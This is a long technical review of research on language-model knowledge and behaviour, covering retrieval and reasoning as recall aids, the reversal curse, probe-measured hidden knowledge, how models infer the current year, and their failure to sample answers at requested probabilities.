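Retrieved text gives a model more tokens to process before it answers, and each token allows further computation that later tokens can use. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether this extra computation helps on its own by replacing the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6 per cent with no reasoning to 26.2 per cent with the filler. Writing the sentence once helped less, so length made a difference. The benefit stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens, then declined, and never matched that of real reasoning.

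Related facts helped more. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement from reasoning, measured as the chance that at least one of several sampled answers is right. Since all these facts came from the model itself, a reminder can help a model produce facts that it has stored but cannot recall directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that reasoning recovers 40 to 65 per cent of such facts in models trained to reason. A retrieved document can act as the same kind of reminder.

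Extra processing is unlikely to explain most of Fang and colleagues' results. In their experiments, Llama 3.1 8B always wrote out its reasoning, so it had additional tokens to work with even without retrieval. Retrieval still raised its MMLU accuracy from 71.6 to 77.7 per cent. When they took the majority of several answers to each question, accuracy was 75.3 per cent without retrieval and 81.0 with it, so retrieval added nearly as much when the model had already done far more computation.

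Another weakness in the argument is that a compute multiplier measures how much a technique improves accuracy but can't show that the improvement came from unused training data. The majority vote alone used no text from the corpus, yet it improved accuracy as much as 2.1 times the training compute would, by the same curve that Fang and colleagues used for retrieval.

Evidence on irrelevant text also counts against extra processing as an explanation. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) reported that adding random documents to the prompt could raise accuracy by up to 35 per cent. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in the original set-up, which cut answers off after 15 tokens and gave the instructions as plain text without the models' chat format. With longer answers allowed and better prompts, the benefit disappeared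 for several newer models and became much weaker for Llama 3.

It is harder to rule out that the retrieved documents help by reminding the model of answers it has already stored. Cuconasu and colleagues found that documents on the right topic lowered accuracy when they did not contain the answer, which suggests that a related passage is not always a useful cue. But the prompts also included a document with the answer, so the other passages could distract the model from it. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues report a test in which the model sees only related training documents with the answer removed. If accuracy in such a test rose almost as much as with the full documents, the model must have already stored most of the answers, whereas if the gain disappeared, the full documents had been supplying information that the model could not produce from its weights, even with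 a reminder.

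## Facts that are stored but not recalled

If retrieved documents often work as reminders, models must often store facts that they fail to produce when asked. In the best-known example, whether a model produces a fact depends only on word order.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities. Some put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and others put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always in the same order. The researchers then asked about the facts in both orders, using new wordings. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

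| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A program could answer every question from a table of names and descriptions, because it can search either column. Models could reverse a statement in their prompt, so their trouble is with reversing statements they learned from training.

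Sampling can't explain the zeros, because the models, when given a description, assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. In 11 of 12 training runs the random name was slightly more probable, although no individual difference was statistically significant. The models had apparently not learned these facts in the reverse direction at all.

The same gap appears in a milder form with real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, and it was right 79 per cent of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs to test in reverse. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right for only 33 per cent of these pairs, even though they counted a pair as right if any of ten attempts was correct. They didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and its post-training may have discouraged answers about private individuals. But Llama-1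 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why training works in one direction

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that next-token training on a sentence such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" directly reinforces predicting the title from the name. A question about the composer requires predicting the name from the title. Berglund and colleagues suggest that each update may add information about the title to the model's internal vector for the name. Adding information about the name to the vector for the title would help with later questions about the composer, but it wouldn't improve the current prediction, so the gradient doesn't favor it.

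Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer with fixed attention. After an entity s and a relation r, the model gives each possible answer y the score

½ (W[y, s] + W[y, r]),

where W is a matrix of learned weights. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises W[Bob, Alice]. Naming Bob's wife depends on W[Alice, Bob], which is a separate number, and nothing trains it because Bob has only ever been an answer. The trained model therefore gives every possible wife the same score.

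An n-gram count has the same limitation. If the title always comes at the end of the sentence, counting what follows it will never produce the composer. The two-column table works because its builder chose to treat each sentence as a pair. The training data does give a language model some basis for the same inference, because people often state a fact in both orders, so a statement in one order makes the other more likely to occur somewhere in the corpus.

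Next-token training seems to fail to teach models to reverse facts, even when the training data contains many examples. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained small transformers on 20,000 invented facts. The training data stated 19,800 of them in both directions and the other 200 only in the forward direction. Models trained to predict the next token still scored close to zero when asked to reverse those 200.

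Training a network to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides raised the score to 100 per cent. Masking also worked with a standard next-token model when the researchers placed before each sentence a copy with some words hidden. This method brought Gemma 3 4B to 45 per cent on the invented celebrities from the 2023 study. But when the masking never hid the name that answers the reversed question, accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where the researchers could test this. So training must at some point require the model to predict that name from the rest of the fact.

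Even then, the model may store the fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal states for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart. They also used a linear probe and found no distinctive step from a fact to its reverse, although a more complicated relationship could still exist.

Ma and colleagues found a remedy that adds statements such as "The name of Bob is Bob" to the training data, without adding any reversed facts. In their one-layer model, gradient descent favours weight matrices built from few independent patterns. If the weights from Alice to Bob, from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob are all 1, the matrix with the fewest such patterns also has a weight of 1 from Bob to Alice.

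They then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples, and its accuracy on reversed questions rose from about zero to 50 per cent. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers and 10 per cent when they were three tokens long. The method worked only if the training data also included the question "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Alice". This example trains the model to answer a question about a wife with Alice's name, so the result fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding.

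In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because most things are mentioned so rarely that some facts will always appear in only one order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, was about 80 per cent accurate on one reversal task, while Llama scored zero.

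### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

The reversal experiments show that a model can fail to learn one direction of a fact. A model might also store the answer to a question and still not give it. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question and a given way of scoring answers,

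K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

Knowledge is perfect when K is 1. The paper calls a score external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it also uses the model's internal states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

The study tested three open models from 2024 on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The external scores were the model's probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the model's probability of judging the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's state after it processed the question and a candidate answer.

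One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
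| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above the wrong ones, but it gives "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being right and scores "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group". This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the answers.

The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average difference was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. These differences are relative, so 40 per cent could mean a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7. Llama's gap was small largely because Llama was good at judging answers when prompted to.

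Information about who manufactures the B58 must come from the model, because the linear probe can't have stored it. The probe has only a few thousand weights, and the researchers trained it on facts that did not overlap with the test questions. This weakens the usual objection that a probe may compute the property itself.

The comparison with the external scores is less secure. The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external one, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. They also trained the probe on 2,000 questions with answers labelled right or wrong, whereas the external scores used no labels. A fairer comparison would put some of those labelled answers in the prompt before asking the model to judge a new one. Finally, they used only one wording of each question, although their definition covers all wordings.

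More surprisingly, the probe sometimes identified right answers that the models never gave. For 56 per cent of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the list. The probe then ranked it above every wrong answer in 9 per cent of all questions. The figure was 7.2 per cent under stricter conditions, including that the model had a less than 1 per cent probability of generating the added answer.

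Luck explains little of this. Judging by the number of answers graded, the models gave more than 200 different wrong answers to a typical question about a spouse, so a random ranking would put the right answer first less than 1 per cent of the time. The probe might still favour real names over the odd ones that turn up in 1,000 samples. One way to test this would be to add a real but wrong name that the model had never produced and check how often the probe ranked it first.

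Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to use. Greedy decoding answered 21.2 per cent of questions correctly, and choosing the sampled answer the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7 per cent. When the researchers made sure the candidates included the right answer, the probe ranked it highest 32.0 per cent of the time.

### Testing for stored facts without internal states

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues used only answers to test whether the models had stored facts, so they could include commercial models whose internal states are not public. They tested 13 models released in 2025 on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

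To test whether a model had encoded the fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text up to the bassist's name, usually about 100 words. The model then had to complete the sentence or, in a separate test, answer a question about it. They collected eight answers to each test and counted the fact as encoded if, on either test, more than half of the answers they could grade were right.

A fact counted as known only if the model passed four tests on it without the passage. Two tests used different wordings to ask for the bassist, and the other two reversed the question to ask for the band. The researchers ran these four tests with and without reasoning, but never allowed reasoning in the encoding tests.

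| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning | Recovered by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4% |

The last column shows the share of encoded facts that a model could recall with reasoning, out of those it couldn't recall without it. Models trained to reason recovered between 40 and 65 per cent. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models had no such training and instead followed a prompt to write out their steps.

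Larger Gemma models encoded far more facts, but they also left more encoded facts unrecalled. Without reasoning, the smallest model encoded but did not recall 13 per cent of all facts, compared with 40 per cent for the largest. GPT-4.1 recalled more without reasoning than GPT-5 did, so newer models are not always better at direct recall.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning made the models trained to reason more consistent, which suggests that it doesn't help them only by producing more varied answers, one of which may happen to be right. More variety alone would raise the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts, but it wouldn't make the models more consistent. The three larger Gemma models became less consistent when they reasoned.

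Models could also be inferring the answer from other facts. The researchers argue against this, noting that reasoning recovered less than 20 per cent of the facts that had failed the encoding tests. But a model that lacks a fact often lacks related ones too, so this comparison can't fully separate inference from recall. The filler and reminder experiments in *Thinking to Recall* are better evidence that reasoning can help a model recall stored facts.

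### How much depends on the definitions

The two definitions alone create a gap. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each test would pass at least one of two tests 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.1²) but all four only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). These figures are close to the scores of the best models in the table, even though every test in this example is equally hard.

The same arithmetic affects the results for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3 per cent of those from the least-viewed. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

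However, if all tests were independent and equally hard, pass rates of 93 and 77 per cent on each test would produce those encoding scores. The shares passing all four tests would then be 75 and 35 per cent, a gap of 40 points instead of the observed 21. A large gap in recall alongside a small gap in encoding therefore doesn't show that rarity affects recall more than storage.

Real tests are not independent, because a model that has never stored a fact will probably fail all of them, so the definitions have a smaller effect. A better comparison uses only the direct questions, which have the same answer as the encoding tests. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and all four questions for about 65 per cent. About half of its apparent recall failures therefore come from the reversed questions.

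The remaining 17 per cent is better evidence that recall depends on context, although the model still had to pass both direct questions but only one encoding test. Lucky sampling probably doesn't explain the high encoding scores, because the best models still scored high when a pass required more than 99 per cent of the graded answers to be right.

A more serious problem is that the long passage may let a model infer the answer instead of retrieving it. The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to reject answers that were easy to guess. But its instructions give "tennis player" as an excellent choice after text that introduces Liam Broady as a "British professional", and a model could often guess that without having heard of him. Gemma 3 1B passed the test on only 14.3 per cent of the facts, so simple guessing can't be common, but a larger model may infer much more from the same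 passage. Repeating the test with facts from after the models' training data ended would show how much they can infer.

Passing the encoding test also doesn't require much understanding of the fact. A search of Wikipedia for the longest match, like the one Liu and colleagues ran on their corpora, would complete every sentence correctly but answer none of the short questions. A model that had memorised the paragraph word for word would likewise count as having encoded the fact.

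### Reversed questions in multiple choice

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 answered 74 per cent of reversed questions about encoded facts and 82.9 per cent of direct ones. This gap is much smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found with invented celebrities, probably because a real fact often appears in both orders somewhere in the training data. Calderon and colleagues defined "reversed" by the order in one Wikipedia passage, so they were not testing facts that models had seen in only one order.

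When the models could choose from four options, the disadvantage disappeared. Reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models had stored the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

But a model can answer a reversed multiple-choice question using only the forward association. If the question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed and one option is Love and Money, the model can recall that band's bassist, following the order in the Wikipedia text, and check whether the name matches. Success in multiple choice therefore shows that the model has stored the fact, but not that it has stored the reverse association.

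Reasoning may help with reversed questions in a similar way. It raised GPT-5's accuracy by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2. A model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list famous actors and recall each one's mother until it reached Tom Cruise. It would then find the answer without having learned the fact in that direction.

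### Two explanations of hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues think the limit lies in how models generate text. In their most extreme cases, a model's internal states are enough to rank the right answer first, but the model doesn't produce it in 1,000 sampled attempts, so they call for research on better decoding methods. Calderon and colleagues, whose team includes three of the same researchers, suggest the problem may be the prompt. They think a fact that seems accessible only through internal states may appear in the output when the context is closer to the one in which the model learned it.

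The evidence so far doesn't show which account is correct. Gekhman and colleagues measured the internal states without altering them, so they didn't show that the information the probe used could change an answer. They also tested models with seven to nine billion parameters, while Calderon and colleagues base their account mainly on much larger ones. Gemma 3 12B failed to encode 35 per cent of the Wikipedia facts even when given the passage, which suggests that models of this size lack many facts.

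One could test this directly by taking the questions for which the probe ranked the right answer first but the model never gave it, then either adding a relevant passage that doesn't contain the answer or letting the model reason first. If the model then gave the answer, the original prompt was the obstacle. The knowledge might not count as hidden under the 2025 definition, because a score based on the model's probabilities after it had written out its reasoning would still be external. If the model still didn't give the answer, that would support the view that the limit is in generation. Neither paper reports such a test.

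## What year it is, by verb tense and by direct question

The OLMo2 base models gave the wrong year when asked what year it was, but the verb tenses they used were about right for the end of their training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured tense by prompting each model with "In 1960 there", repeating the prompt with other years, and recording the probabilities of the next word. They counted "was" and "were" as past tense, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. These five words together account for more than 90 per cent of the probability on average in every base model they tested. The associative current year, or tense year, is the first year for which the present and future words are together more probable than the past ones.

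The same definition works on counts from a corpus. These are invented:

| Year | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" | Share in past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 850 | 150 | 85% |
| 2021 | 420 | 180 | 70% |
| 2022 | 190 | 160 | 54% |
| 2023 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| 2024 | 5 | 75 | 6% |

The tense year here is 2023. The method works because people rarely write "In 2022 there were" until late 2022 or afterwards, and a corpus that ends in 2023 holds little text from that period. For the same reason, the estimate can easily be too early. If the example had 40 fewer past-tense sentences about 2022, its tense year would be 2022.

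### Estimating when the training data end

Across 13 base models, the tense year differed from the training data cutoff by 0.85 years on average. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the error to 0.75 years. An earlier method based on perplexity was off by 2.71 years.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the perplexity method, which uses monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles to find the month whose versions a model predicts best. That month need not be the latest in the training data. The RedPajama model's training data include a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but Cheng and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in the data came from older versions, largely through web crawls, and that the model best predicted versions from mid-2019.

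The tense measure is probably less affected by old copies because it compares tenses separately for each year. A page from 2015 rarely mentions 2022, so it barely changes the balance of tenses for 2022, however many copies the corpus holds. The results fit this explanation. On the five models trained on the Pile, which has relatively little web-crawl text, the two methods had similar errors of about five and six months. On the other eight, the tense year was off by 1.1 years on average and the perplexity estimate by 4.1 years.

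The measure completely separates the models with a 2020 cutoff from those with a 2023 cutoff. It gives 2019 or 2020 for every model in the first group and 2021 to 2024 for every model in the second. This is better evidence for the measure than its average error of 0.85 years, because the 13 models have only those two cutoff years, and answering 2023 every time would give an average error of 1.15 years. Eight of the estimates were early, four were exact and one was late.

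### Counting tenses in the corpus

Van Adrichem and colleagues also built two count models from samples of OLMo2's training data. The n-gram model counts only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. The co-occurrence model counts any sentence that contains both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. OLMo2's pre-training has two stages, first on a large collection of general web text, then on a smaller, more carefully selected one.

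| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram counts | 2020 | 2024 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo2, 1 billion parameters | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 2022 | 2024 |

The models' tense year hardly changed within a stage but shifted when the data changed. The stage 2 counts cover only the second collection, but by then the models had trained on both. The later, smaller collection therefore seems to have largely determined the final tense year.

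The models' tense probabilities also match the n-gram counts for individual years. The cross-entropy between them was 0.34 to 0.36, compared with 0.48 to 0.74 for a baseline that used the same mix of tenses for every year. Part of the models' cross-entropy comes from the unpredictability of the tenses, so their divergence from the counts is smaller than the cross-entropy.

Here the network learned roughly what a simple count finds, unlike with the random languages and the pattern of threes. The link between year and tense is much easier to learn because the year and the verb are close together and many sentences contain both.

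The regularity seems to depend on the prompt containing a year. When a prompt named an event instead, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo2 models preferred the past tense even for events after their cutoff. Asking for the most recent winner or host of a recurring event did not reveal the date either. The base models gave the latest correct answer to 4 per cent of such prompts and an older one to 81 per cent.

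### Asking for the year

The declarative current year, or stated year, is the average of the years a model gives for ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is". The table also shows how much the answers varied between prompts, the average probability of the chosen year, and the year that most often follows the word "in" in that stage's training data.

| OLMo2 model | Stated year | Standard deviation | Probability | Most frequent year |
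|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, after stage 1 | 2015 | 2.3 | 4.3% | 2008 |
| 7 billion, after stage 1 | 2016 | 3.7 | 5.0% | 2008 |
| 1 billion, after stage 2 | 2011 | 15.0 | 6.1% | 2010 |
| 7 billion, after stage 2 | 2016 | 3.8 | 5.7% | 2010 |
| 1 billion, after instruction training | 2023 | 0 | 60.0% | 2023 |
| 7 billion, after instruction training | 2023 | 0 | 52.5% | 2023 |

The base models' answers don't match the cutoff or consistently match the most frequent year, but it isn't clear that they should. A base model continues documents, and a document containing "Today, the year is" could come from any year or be a story set in the future. By Wagner and Abend's argument, a good model of text should spread its probability over many years, so a top answer with a probability of 5 per cent may be reasonable. The low stated year therefore doesn't show that the base model lacks information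 about the date, and the tense year shows that it has some.

Instruction training changes how the model interprets the prompt, and the year it gives comes from the training examples. Van Adrichem and colleagues retrained the smaller model on instruction data in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount. In all eight versions, the stated year was within one year of the target. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, the model answered 2021 to nine of the ten prompts and gave no year in response to the other. The model had apparently learned a date close to the cutoff in pre-training, and practice at following instructions was enough to make it state that date.

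Another possible source for 2021 is web text about chatbots, because OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cutoff of GPT-3.5. Some later assistants report the same date, although their knowledge extends further. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events to find the date after which their scores dropped. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, but its scores dropped in September 2023, and OpenAI's stated cutoff is July 2024. Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, but its scores held up until November 2024, the cutoff its developer states. Copying from earlier chatbots could explain gpt-oss-120b's error, but *LLMLagBench* did not test that.

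A measured cutoff also depends on the questions. On the same news questions, the scores of Llama 3.3 70B dropped in February 2023 and again that September. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on monthly US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and found that its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. Meta, which developed the model, states a cutoff of December 2023. People keep writing about a given month for years afterwards, so a corpus probably contains too few mentions of the most recent figures for a model to learn them.

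### Finding the tense signal inside the model

To find out how OLMo2's 7-billion-parameter model gets from a year to a tense, van Adrichem and colleagues exchanged part of its internal state between prompts. Take "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there", and let b and s be the model's internal states at the last token of each year. The researchers trained a single direction, a vector u of length 1, so that replacing b with

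b + (u · (s − b)) u

would make the model continue the 1960 prompt in the tense that suits 2040. This copies the value of s along one direction and leaves the rest of b unchanged.

They trained the direction on 20,480 pairs of prompts with years from 1000 to 4000 and tested it on 1,024 others. In 14 per cent of the test pairs both years require the same tense, so a swap that has no effect scores 14 per cent, as a random direction did. They found a direction that controlled the tense in layers 4 to 22, but found none when they repeated the training on a network with random weights.

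This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing the state changed the output. However, the direction encodes the year in the prompt, not the current year. The model compares the two somewhere, and the swap changes only the year in the prompt. Most years between 1000 and 4000 are also far from 2023, so the test provides little evidence about exactly where the model divides past from future.

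In early layers the direction isn't specific to dates. When the researchers took the value from a sum, such as "999 − 1 + 1789 is", the swap still produced the intended tense more than 90 per cent of the time in five layers. By layer 22 the rate had fallen to 35 per cent.

They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year. When they switched off parts of the network, the tokens that affected the answer varied with the wording of the question, and the first token often had the largest effect even when it had nothing to do with time. Some difference is unavoidable because a direct question contains no year to classify. The model has to produce one, which is often harder, as it is with reversed facts.

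### Changing the year

Developers often give an assistant the date in a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation. The templates of many open models insert the date automatically, as Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) describe in *The Date You Didn't Set*. Models respond to it, but not always sensibly. In tests of six models, replacing one plausible date with another changed a median of 6.6 per cent of answers to unrelated questions from right to wrong or the reverse.

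Van Adrichem and colleagues trained OLMo2's 1-billion-parameter model with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 in the prompt with each year from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the new year for 94.6 per cent of the 351 targets, but the tense year matched for only six (1.7 per cent). The tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all six targets must have been close to its original value.

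Results for larger models are more mixed:

| Model | Stated year matches | Tense year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The 53.3 per cent is a partial success, especially since a tense year just one year off the target counts as a failure. The paper, however, describes the results as a failure across model families.

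The best evidence that the tense year and the stated year are separate comes from editing the weights of the 1-billion-parameter model. Edits aimed at the tense year brought it within six years of all eight targets, which ranged from 1988 to 2223, while the stated year remained 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year hit all eight targets exactly and left the tense year between 2020 and 2023. If both years came from a single stored date, changing that date should have moved both. The edits could have bypassed such a date, since the researchers fitted each one to a particular kind of sentence, but then the system prompt should have had more effect on the tense year.

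Small OLMo2 models seem to contain the date in two almost unconnected forms. It is uncertain how far this extends, because the editing and the search for mechanisms covered only OLMo2. The main results also come from one English phrase, although six other sentence openings gave a similar shift from past to present. The measure would need redesigning for a language such as Chinese, whose verbs don't change with tense.

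Larger and newer models can also give answers that don't match the date in the prompt. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict past economic outcomes and to mark whether each was already known to it. When they told it to answer as if the outcome were still in the future, the share marked as already known fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but accuracy stayed at about 75 per cent.

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on a July 2025 reform that reduced Vietnam's provinces from 63 to 34. When the question mentioned the reform, 20 models could name the new province for at least half of the old addresses. Without that reminder, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11 per cent of addresses.

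Putting today's date in the system prompt often didn't help. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 per cent of their answers. Starting the question with "As of" and the date worked better. For GPT-6, it reduced the share of these outdated answers by 74 percentage points compared with the system prompt. With this wording and reasoning switched on, seven of eight models gave no outdated answers.

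Some of these answers may be reasonable, because a person who mentions an abolished district may want the old province. So Phan and Nguyen also asked about places by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then usually gave the new province first, which suggests their earlier answers had followed the wording of the question. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82 per cent of the names that had also existed before the reform.

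## Choosing at random and reproducing the spread of human answers

Instruction training made OLMo2 settle on a single year. This helps when a question has one right answer but hurts when answers should vary from one call to the next, such as when a user wants a coin toss or a researcher wants to simulate a thousand survey respondents.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven other models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise. For each value of p they made 100 separate calls, so the model could not see its earlier answers. With p at 45 per cent, Gemini answered "1" in two calls out of 100. All eight models switched abruptly from nearly always answering "0" to nearly always answering "1" as p passed 50 per cent. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the maximum, made almost no difference.

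The models respond to the percentages requested in the prompt. When asked to choose "sun" and "moon" 50 per cent of the time each, Gemini chose "sun" 98 per cent of the time. When Yang and Zhang lowered the requested share of "sun" to 49 per cent and listed it first in the prompt, Gemini never chose it.

They also tried a problem from genetics, in which a fragment of RNA matches two genes equally well. Another 1,000 fragments have matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B, and the model must assign this one so that the final totals reflect the true proportions. All five models worked out that they should answer "A" 40 per cent of the time, but they almost never gave that answer. Always choosing the likelier gene would assign every ambiguous fragment to gene B, though it would make sense if the aim were to be right about each fragment, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example.

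### Many answers in one reply

Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, where they describe sampling as a surprising strength of large models. They showed each model a table of how often various combinations of letters had occurred, then asked for a long list of new samples in a single reply (84 samples for a table with 12 combinations). The lists from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini matched the table more closely than samples from Python's random number generator did.

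The models' lists matched the target shares too closely to be random. The study measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares and runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. By a rough calculation, 84 random draws from the 12-combination table would have an average error of about 0.14. The models' errors were lower, probably because they multiplied each share by 84 and wrote out that many copies of each combination. One DeepSeek model's written reasoning included exactly this plan, with a note that the list should be shuffled afterwards but that the model couldn't do so. A standard test for correlation between successive entries gives about 2 for independent draws, but it gave less than 0.7 for all six models.

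The two studies agree when compared at the same number of answers per reply. When Pournemat and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for one sample per prompt, it strongly favoured the frequent combinations and rarely gave the others. When Yang and Zhang asked Gemini for several answers in one reply, the average over those answers moved towards the requested share. On their scale, 0 means the model gives answers at the right frequencies, and 1 means it switches completely from one answer to the other when the requested share passes 50 per cent. Gemini scored close to 1 on its first answer, while its averages scored 0.50 over two answers, 0.25 over three and 0.14 over ten.

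The improvement came from later answers compensating for earlier ones, so replies varied too little. With p at 15 per cent, about 18 per cent of ten-answer lists should contain three or more "1"s, but most models' lists clustered around exactly one "1". Qwen 3 gave no "1" in 98.8 per cent of its lists.

Some uses need separate, unpredictable choices. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked newer Gemini models to choose which of four servers to inspect, giving each an equal chance so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server so rarely that an attacker who always chose it would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if each server had an equal chance of being inspected.

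### Two ways to get heads every time

With greedy decoding, a model that correctly gives "heads" a probability of 0.7 will still answer "heads" every time. The frequency of "heads" in its answers is therefore 0.3 too high, an error that sampling from the model's probabilities would remove.

Most of these experiments did use sampling, so the problem must be in the probabilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A 70 per cent of the time and B otherwise, and it answered A in all 200 calls. On some of their tasks, the leading answer's score, before conversion to a probability, was more than 14 nats above the next, which gives the second answer a probability of less than one in a million. With a gap of 14 nats, a 70/30 split would require a temperature of 14/ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, but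 the developer allows a maximum of 2.

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the distribution instead, its average error on five such tasks fell from 0.52 to 0.03. They describe this as a split between what the model knows and what it does. But the prompt had already stated the distribution, so the model could largely copy it. The result shows that a number in the prompt may not control the probabilities of the answers, but it isn't evidence of anything the model learned in training.

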